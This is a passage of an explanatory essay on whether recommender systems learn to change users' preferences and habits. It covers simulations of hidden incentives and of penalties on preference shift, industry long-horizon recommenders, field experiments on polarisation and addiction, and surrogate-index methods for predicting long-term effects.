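Krueger and colleagues built a very simple test to show that the choice of training method can reveal an incentive. At each step, a model has to predict two random numbers, both with a mean of 0. The first always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of 0 if the model's previous prediction of the first number was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise.

The best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers. For a prediction c of the first number, the expected squared error is

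E[(c − y)²] = 1 + c²

Raising c to just above 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. This lowers the total error only if σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² at 1, a model that always predicts 0 has a total expected error of 2 per step, while one that keeps c just above 0.5 has about 1.25 per step after the first.

Ordinary training almost never found the better strategy, even though the incentive for it was present. Training adjusts c to reduce the current error, which always pulls c back towards 0, and the adjustment leaves out c's effect on the next number.

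Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of the model in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to keep c above 0.5 has a smaller error than the others, so it is more likely to be kept and copied. The measure of performance was the same as before, but the models now often sacrificed accuracy at one step to make the next one easier. This happened more with large populations, which are more likely to contain such a copy by chance, and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more opportunities to select it.

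The outer loop revealed the incentive even when it compared the copies' current error after every step. A copy that predicts above 0.5 now probably did so one step ago too, so its current error already reflects the benefit. A company that compares versions of a recommender and launches the winner may select for effects on users in a similar way.

### Zero discount does not guarantee a myopic system

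Another test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes one point off the next. A program that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0 so that future rewards don't count, which means a program that maximizes only its current reward should defect.

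The programs did defect when trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Population-based training often led them to cooperate instead. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, also led to cooperation in some runs, even though it has no outer loop. In three of five runs with γ at 0, the programs kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

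The cause was a misleading correlation. The program usually repeats its last move, so cooperation tends to follow cooperation and get a reward of 0, while defection tends to follow defection and get −0.5. Q-learning partly credited the current move with the effect of the previous one. An engineer who sets the discount factor to zero therefore can't assume that the system will ignore its effects on users.

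### What happened in simulated feeds

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose only task was to predict clicks. Showing people an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic. People became more likely to return if the top article matched their interests, and less likely if it didn't. Readers' interests and the mix of readers therefore changed under any training method, and the experiment tested whether the outer loop would make them change more.

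With population-based training, the models became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and the mix of readers and their interests both changed faster. Interests also changed more overall, but only when a model's accuracy was above about 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. This fits the view that a model has to be fairly good at prediction before selection can favour its effects on people. The pattern held as long as the mix of readers changed faster than their interests and all types of reader were about equally common at the start.

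Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a model makes its current environment easier to predict, a competing model gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the simulated recommender. It would also be difficult to apply on a real platform, because the method depends on the environments not influencing one another, and groups of users on one platform share creators and often training data.

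Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a system with a long horizon from the start. Their program makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The most left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on the left-wing source and a 10% chance for each of the other two. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume, based on research into political polarisation, that seeing the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side later.

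The program learned a policy with three phases. For about a quarter of the session, it tested the user's tastes. In the next quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing content, though they were unlikely to click on it. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing content, which they had become more likely to click on. It treated right-wing users the opposite way and left the centrist's tastes alone. Showing the left-wing user a right-wing item at the start loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 20 recommendations still to come, the program gains clicks overall if that item raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

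That would be a very large effect for one article, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often the strategy would be worthwhile for real systems. It does show that a standard method reliably learns the strategy when the effect exists. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for ten recommendations and then stuck to the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce a policy that polarises people even when a safer policy would do almost as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the alternative's ten random choices would still include about three items from the opposing side.

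### Which live systems look beyond the next click

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a YouTube system the cleanest public case of formal reinforcement learning in a production recommender. The system, described by researchers in 2019, ran only part of the recommender. It learned from the logged choices of earlier recommenders, and engineers judged it mainly by how long people spent watching. YouTube's current ranking model also estimates longer-term value.

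Many companies now use reinforcement learning, but often without a long horizon. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses it to train a system called OneRec. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), training with one reward raised watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, note that this training aligns OneRec with a separate model that scores recommendations, rather than optimising long-term reward. They add that the models that gather candidates typically ignore long-term reward too. Their alternative accounts for later rewards within a listening session, with γ at 0.9, but they tested it only on logged data.

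Other live systems do plan over a session. *RecoMind* (2025) reports an A/B test on a video platform with 40 million users, which compared a Q-learning policy that planned ahead with one that chose the best next item. The Q-learning policy increased the number of videos people watched by 8.85% and the number they watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. This is good evidence that training can detect effects beyond the next click, but a better sequence of videos could explain the gains without any lasting change in what people like.

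LinkedIn looks further ahead when it decides whether to send a notification as a push message, show it as a badge on the app icon, or hold it back. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the company first deployed a form of Q-learning. They then trained a new model on past sequences of decisions, each labelled with the total reward that followed over a fixed period. In use, the model picks actions that its training data associate with high totals. The rewards include members' actual visits, with a penalty for sending too many notifications. The new model raised the number of sessions by 0.72% compared with Q-learning. If a notification helps form a habit of visiting, the extra visits within the fixed period raise the total reward credited to sending it.

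Kuaishou has gone furthest towards rewarding a change in the user state. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks each viewer's relationship with each creator, from the first click to following the creator and sending paid virtual gifts. The system estimates the future value of that relationship, even when interactions are far apart, and uses the estimate to adjust the creator's ranking score. From July to October 2024, the company ran it for 20% of users of the live-stream feed on Kwai, one of its apps. Revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.4%. If gifts produced most of the revenue, the average giver must have spent considerably more.

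In a later test on Kuaishou's short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.131% and the share of users returning each week by 0.021%. Li and colleagues consider even that small gain in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's scale. The results are also relevant to Freitas-Groff's doubts about noise, because they show that a system can learn from rare, delayed rewards. Only about 0.01% of the training examples involved a gift, so the system also learned from clicks and views, which are much more common.

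The incentive is revealed by design here, since training favours recommendations that make viewers more attached to creators. The experiment does not show that anyone's tastes changed, because revenue and retention would also rise if the system had only become better at finding creators whom viewers would have liked anyway. *SaFRO* (2026) reports live tests of a system of this kind in Kuaishou's search, and compares its method with earlier retention algorithms using a simulator of next-day return.

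A company can also reward later behaviour without reinforcement learning. In *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided reinforcement learning at Taobao, the Chinese shopping service, because it takes a lot of computing and its training is unstable. Their ranking model predicts labels that credit a video with the time the user then spends watching related videos in the same session. Another label counts the user's viewing of the same creator's videos over seven days. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach at Pinterest.

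These labels can reveal the same incentive, because a video gets a higher score if watching it makes people more interested in what follows. They can also credit a video for later viewing it didn't cause. At Taobao, videos further down the feed appeared to lead to much more viewing because only the most active users scroll that far, so Chen and colleagues correct for position. Knowing which later behaviour counts in a recommender's targets is therefore more useful for judging whether training might reward it for changing people than knowing whether the company uses reinforcement learning.

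### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommendation policy would change people's preferences before launching it. Engineers train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and predicts how those preferences will develop. The engineers then run the new policy on simulated users, feeding each simulated choice back into the model to predict the next one.

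The next step is to compare the predicted preferences with a baseline. Let x(t) be the item a person chooses at step t, u(t) the person's preferences under the new policy, and b(t) the baseline preferences. All three are lists of numbers, and combining an item with a set of preferences, as X does with its embeddings, gives the engagement. The shift is

D = Σₜ E[x(t) · u(t) − x(t) · b(t)]

D measures how much of the engagement depends on the person having changed. After 30 rounds of the football feed, the person's taste for football had risen from 0.6 to 0.945. If the baseline is the original taste, a football video at that point adds 0.945 − 0.6 = 0.345 to D.

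Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the preferences people had at the start, and those they would develop if the platform recommended items at random. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts. The penalised system maximises the sum of three scores for the items it chooses, one based on people's current preferences and one on each baseline.

They tested this on simulated users. These users could have different tastes, some of which made their choices less random, and that made the users easier to satisfy. The table gives total scores for four systems trained directly on these users.

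| System | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but people would have found its recommendations worthless if they had judged them by their initial tastes. The myopic system pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon does not prevent shifts. The penalty kept people much closer to both baselines and reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that launches changes for gains of a fraction of a percent would not consider it slight.

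In practice, engineers would have to rely on the learned model of users. In the simulation, this model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly but put the difference between their total scores at 6.0 instead of 9.7. It overestimated the score of the unpenalised system. On a real platform, nobody could check the model's estimates of preferences directly, because the company observes only choices. Carroll and colleagues say that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ.

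### Who chooses the baseline

Someone has to decide which changes count as the system's fault. If the baseline is a user's initial tastes, the penalty is the same whether the user came to love jazz or slid into conspiracy videos. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the related problem that if a fixed model of a person's tastes is used to judge recommendations, someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed would keep getting little political content.

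Removing a reward for changing people is different from adding a reward for keeping them the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removal, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. Carroll and colleagues add the random baseline partly because they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

Random recommendations also change people's tastes, however. In the football model, a feed split evenly between football and cooking would move the person's taste for football from 0.6 to about 0.504 after 30 rounds, nearly erasing the original preference. If 90% of the available videos were about cooking, random recommendations would move that taste to about 0.12. The "natural" result depends on what is in the catalogue, and creators fill the catalogue partly in response to what earlier algorithms rewarded.

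Nobody can observe how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider all the available content, so Carroll and colleagues present random recommendations as a practical substitute. They also expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless changes. The company's designers choose the baselines and decide how heavily to weigh each one against engagement, and the users whose tastes are at stake have no say in either decision.

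## What experiments show about lasting changes in users

Carroll and colleagues could measure a shift in tastes because they had simulated the users. With real people, researchers need to assign feeds at random, since people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. The experiment has to run long enough for slow changes to appear, and researchers have to keep measuring after the treatment ends to see whether the changes last. They also need to change the ranking without changing which posts are available. Paying people to quit Facebook removes both their friends' posts and the algorithm that ranks them, so researchers can't tell which of the two mattered.

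A lasting effect may not be a change in the person. People used the app more for weeks after the sleep-reminder campaign, and Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithm had learned about them. None of the main field experiments meets all of these conditions, and their results differ for habits, political views and well-being.

### Habits

The best evidence on habits comes from *Digital Addiction* (2021). Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today increases the desire to use it later, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

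To test for habits, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every four and a half weeks and fall to 2 minutes a day after another twelve weeks. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, but they look more like a habit that recovers over months than a permanent change.

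To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override a limit. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The surveys had guided people to choose limits that matched their ideal screen time, so the tool alone would probably have reduced use by less.

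Participants predicted the habit effect accurately but hardly acted on it. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have cut down early to make the later reduction easier. They did so by only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account, and possibly not at all. People may therefore know what today's choice will lead to without taking it into account, which matters for Shirali's argument that users can steer an algorithm if they look far enough ahead.

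Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice what the limits removed, because in their model extra use today also strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow. In their later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, they write that addiction drives about a third of social media use. That figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade, whereas the 16% is a direct measurement. The participants had volunteered through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic.

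The experiment shows that these apps are habit-forming, but it doesn't show that ranking is the cause. Messages from friends could also form the habit, and one of the apps is a web browser, which is not a feed. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to change it for months, restore it, and check whether people's use stayed different.

### Political views after switching an algorithm off

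Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved randomly chosen volunteers from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these volunteers spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

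Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on policy issues, or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). The study was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so it is good evidence against a large effect within three months.

However, the participants had been using the algorithmic feeds before the experiment. If those feeds had influenced their views in earlier years, three months without them might not undo the influence. The experiment tested whether people's views depended on continued use of the algorithm, not whether the algorithm had helped to form them.

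### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested moving users both to and from the algorithmic feed. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X, 76% of whom were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

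The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
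| All views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The effects appear to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

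Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. A full reversal would have lowered the combined measure of political views by about 0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a reversal of more than about a quarter of the full effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The researchers then compared what people would see on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later switches the algorithm off would therefore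 still see posts from many of the accounts it had introduced.

So part of the lasting change is in the list of accounts that users follow, which the platform stores and users can edit. The experiment does not show whether unfollowing those accounts would return people's opinions to where they were.

The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who switched it on had previously deliberately chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older and more educated than the others and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. They did not survey people again after the treatment ended. They have strong evidence that X's algorithm changed opinions within seven weeks,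 but more indirect evidence that the change persists.

### Changing which posts and videos people see

Outside researchers can also rearrange a feed themselves. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They counted a political post as hostile if a language model found in it at least four of eight attitudes, which included dislike of the other party and support for political violence. *Science* published the research in 2025.

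After three days of observation, the extension changed the feeds for seven days, and 1,256 people completed the study. The next day, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of these effects with about three years of change in American polarisation, but they did not test whether the effects lasted beyond the next day.

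*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The largest reductions in the index came from adding posts from reliable news sources (0.044) and from promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042). People who received extra news did not become measurably better informed.

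This small effect doesn't contradict the null result from Facebook and Instagram, where an effect of 0.027 could easily have gone undetected. The effect is also uncertain, because Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the estimates for all five alternatives pointed in the same direction. The extension could not change feeds on phones, so a platform making the same changes everywhere might have a larger effect.

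Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect had reached its final size, because users generally adjust to a platform change within about three months. They cite the Google paper behind the Chocolate and Kale example for this figure, but it is not about political attitudes, and Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust to extra adverts. The alternative feeds were also still running when people answered the last survey. The experiment suggests that a ranking can sustain a small change while it remains in use, but it is not evidence that the change would last after the ranking was removed.

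Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube to study its recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, people watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four real YouTube recommendations. A balanced version offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three that agreed with the previous video and one that didn't.

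Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. Both groups' opinions on the issue hardly changed. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the few significant effects were about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Moderates moved modestly towards whichever side the videos took, but making the videos progressively more extreme made no detectable difference.

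People in these experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not adapt to their viewing history. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of personalised recommendations, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Well-being

People's feelings while scrolling respond quickly to what they see. When Piccardi and colleagues put short surveys into the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and almost 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. People shown more hostile posts reported similar increases. But when participants reported their emotions over the previous week in a survey the day after the experiment, the differences were no longer significant.

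Longer experiments have found little change in general well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none over six months. In *Digital Addiction*, people paid to use their apps less scored higher on an overall index of well-being, but the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Since the payments reduced use of the whole app, this result is weak evidence about the effects of ranking.

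The alternative feeds reduced polarisation, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from two feeds, one with added news and one with posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and uncomfortable opinions may be unpleasant to read, or that the changes displaced posts people valued.

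### What a short null result can rule out

These experiments differ greatly in how long they lasted and when they measured the results.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Length of treatment | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Payments for using apps less | 3 weeks | 6 weeks after it ended |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram ranking | 3 months | During treatment |
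| Gauthier and colleagues | X feed setting | 7 weeks | End of treatment |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Position of hostile posts | 7 days | The day after |
| Stray and colleagues | Ranking on three platforms | Up to 6 months | During treatment |
| Liu and colleagues | Video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Immediately afterwards |

According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. Even if feeds now caused all of this growth, taking people off them for three months would prevent a rise of only 0.15 degrees. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an experiment would need about 440,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

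A smaller experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the slow effect is real. Suppose its standard error is 1 degree, about that of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. It would find no significant effect 95% of the time if feeds did nothing, and 94.7% if the slow effect were real. Someone who considered the slow effect 30% likely before a null result should still consider it about 30% likely afterwards. A null result is good evidence against a large, fast effect, though, because if feeds changed ratings by 3 degrees within weeks, the experiment would miss the effect only 15% of the time.

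Claims about effects too slow for a short experiment to detect need other evidence. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the researchers who ran the X experiment suggest that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. This is plausible, but finding no change in partisanship after seven weeks is not evidence that a change will come later.

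Extrapolating from a short effect is just as risky, because some effects grow, as Pandora's did, while others level off or fade. If hostile posts moved people's ratings by another 2 degrees every week, the ratings would move by 104 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The shift Stray and colleagues found after months of alternative feeds was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The feeds and measures were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the effect accumulates.

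*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out another limitation of the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Like other tests on a small share of users, it could not detect changes in what people post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to examine a chronological feed for a whole network. In the model, attention spread more evenly among the accounts that users already engaged with, and the debate became less segregated. These results describe who engages with whom and do not imply that anyone's opinions changed.

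### Rohin Shah's objection and the newer evidence

Rohin Shah criticised the sources used by Vendrov and Nixon as part of a broader argument about evidence. Shah thought that, for a question this complicated, a plausible theory was only slightly better than a random guess, and that even medium-quality data should outweigh it. Shah did not claim that recommender systems were harmless, and did not know whether ranking by engagement was increasing polarisation or whether polarisation was rising for other reasons.

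Shah found another explanation more convincing. People used to see examples of political opponents behaving badly from a pool of a few thousand people, and now the pool is hundreds of millions. If they don't allow for this, their opponents will seem to have become worse even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Recommender systems could still contribute by choosing which examples people see. Piccardi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts.

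The newer experiments support Vendrov and Nixon's description of the software as "extremely addictive", at least in the sense that people form habits and use the apps more than they want to, but they don't show that ranking is the cause. The YouTube and Meta experiments are evidence against a large radicalising effect on most users within minutes or months. The X experiment shows that an algorithm can shift opinions on current issues, but the shift was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, with no detectable change in polarisation. This falls far short of supporting Russell's claim that click-maximising systems helped fascism to return. None of these experiments tested Vendrov and Nixon's claim about damaged relationships, and the closest measure of reduced cognitive capacity was people's own reports of how well they could concentrate.

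## Ways to bring delayed effects into the objective, and their limits

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. No company could run every one long enough to detect slow changes in its users, so companies look for ways to act on delayed effects before they appear. They can predict these effects from early measurements, train the ranking model on later behaviour, or ask people what they value. Each method can go wrong, and companies can find out whether it has only by running a few long experiments.

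### Predicting next year from this week

The simplest forecast assumes that the long-run effect on a metric equals the short-run effect, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. Sigerson and colleagues report that this forecast is often hard to beat with more elaborate methods, at least when the company only has to decide whether to launch. It can work badly for rare events such as booking a holiday, because few people book during a short test.

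A surrogate index combines several early measurements, called surrogates, into one forecast. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a California job-training experiment. Employment data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

To build an index, analysts start with people for whom they already have the long-term outcome Y. They fit a model that predicts Y from the early measurements S and background characteristics X:

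index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and subtract the average for version A from the average for version B. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for this difference to equal the long-run effect. First, the two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the link between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. Third, the early measurements must account for the whole effect, so that among people with the same S and X, those on version B do as well in the long run as those on version A.

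The method can work for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

A hypothetical example shows how the index can fail. A company wants to know how many people will still use its app in a year. In its past data, each extra click in a person's first week is associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of staying. Half of that association exists only because people with more free time both click more and stay longer. Version B of the app uses misleading headlines, which add two clicks per person in the first week. Readers also lose trust, but keep clicking for a few months before they leave.

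| Cause of the change in one-year retention | Index | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra clicks | +2 points | +1 point |
| Lost trust | 0 | −3 points |
| **Total** | **+2 points** | **−2 points** |

Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes it in the same terms, with short-term engagement rising while long-term retention falls. Adding an early measurement of trust might correct the second row, which is why many surrogates are combined, but it would not correct the first. A larger test would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index's confidence intervals leave out errors of this kind, so they are often much narrower than those from the long-run metric.

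A permanent change to a feed's ranking also breaks the assumption because it keeps acting on people after the early measurements are over. A training course may not have this problem, since it ends and its later effects may well pass through what people had gained by then.

Companies can learn the link between early and late results from past experiments instead of past users, so that differences in users' free time don't distort it. But an index with ten components needs at least ten long experiments, and few companies have enough relevant ones. Chance also creates false links. If the users in one group happen to be more active, both its early and its late results will look good, even when the two versions are identical. Splitting each experiment's users in half, and comparing early results from one half with late results from the other, removes this error.

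Even a sound index can stop working once a team optimizes for it. One of the experts gave the example of a team that knows engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. The team could raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but it would then no longer predict 60-day engagement.

### Pinterest's early signs of return

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, has put such early signs into the ranking itself. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* explains how Pinterest's engineers chose them. They looked at what people did on a given day after using Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They then checked which of these people used it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks, as about 4% did.

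Clicks were a misleading sign of whether someone would become a regular user. People with more total clicks on Pins were more likely to become regular users, but the relationship reversed when the engineers counted clicks per Pin shown and compared them with the person's usual rate. Saving Pins and exploring related ones predicted more regular use by both measures.

The engineers turned these findings into three changes to the ranking models:

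- A Pin earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later actions.
- A Pin loses points if the model predicts that the user will open it and abandon it almost at once.
- Pins that interest someone in a new subject count double in training.

Live tests on the home feed counted a session as successful if the user took at least one action, such as a save, search or click. Crediting later actions raised successful sessions by 0.36% in one version, and weekly users by about 0.1%. The change for new subjects raised successful sessions by 0.1%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of subject by 0.18%.

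At first, the penalty for abandoned Pins counted any Pin closed within a second, without further action, as a disappointment. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active and returning less. These users often saved or clicked after looking at a Pin for only half a second, so the penalty counted some Pins that interested them as disappointments. The engineers lowered the limit to half a second for this group. In a month-long test, the new version raised successful sessions by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and the trend in daily and weekly users was positive for both groups.

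The failure shows why an average over all users is a poor check on a surrogate. The successes are good evidence that the rewards bring people back within a month, because Pinterest assigned users at random. But most of the home-feed tests lasted three or four weeks, which is too short to show the full effect on daily users. The analysis behind the rewards was observational. People with longer sessions came back about two hours sooner, but having more free time, such as a free weekend, could explain both.

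### Rewarding behaviour that comes later

Pinterest's engineers describe their rewards as a substitute for an ideal objective, the discounted sum of all future return visits. Reinforcement learning can maximise such a sum directly, but next month's visits count for much only if the discount factor γ is very close to 1. If a user sees 100 posts a day and the discount applies at each post, a visit 30 days away is discounted 3,000 times. It keeps almost none of its value when γ is 0.99, 5% when γ is 0.999, and 74% when γ is 0.9999.

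The system also has to work out which of those 3,000 posts deserves credit for the visit. This is the credit assignment problem. A common solution is to estimate V, the total discounted reward the system can expect from a user in their present state, and to give each recommendation credit for changing it:

credit = r + γ × V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the immediate reward. Suppose the reward is a click, γ is 0.999, and a viewer clicks on 10% of posts. V is then 0.1 / (1 − 0.999), or 100 clicks. The table shows the credit for four posts, two of which slightly change how often the viewer clicks in future.

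| Post | Clicks now | Later click rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post, ignored | 0 | 10% | −0.10 |
| Ordinary post, clicked | 1 | 10% | +0.90 |
| Misleading post, clicked | 1 | 9.9% | −0.10 |
| Habit-forming post, ignored | 0 | 10.1% | +0.90 |

A long horizon is appealing because it gives the misleading post no more reward than a post the viewer ignored, even though the misleading post got a click. But it also gives the habit-forming post as much reward as a click, without the post getting one, only because the post changed the viewer. Lowering γ would remove that reward, but also the protection against misleading posts. Penalties on preference shift are meant to remove only the unwanted reward, but someone has to choose which changes to penalise.

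Noise makes such small effects hard to learn. Pinterest's engineers give other reasons for avoiding reinforcement learning: it needs a lot of data, it has to choose among an enormous number of possible recommendations, and a reward that suits the home feed may not suit search or notifications.

### Asking people what they want

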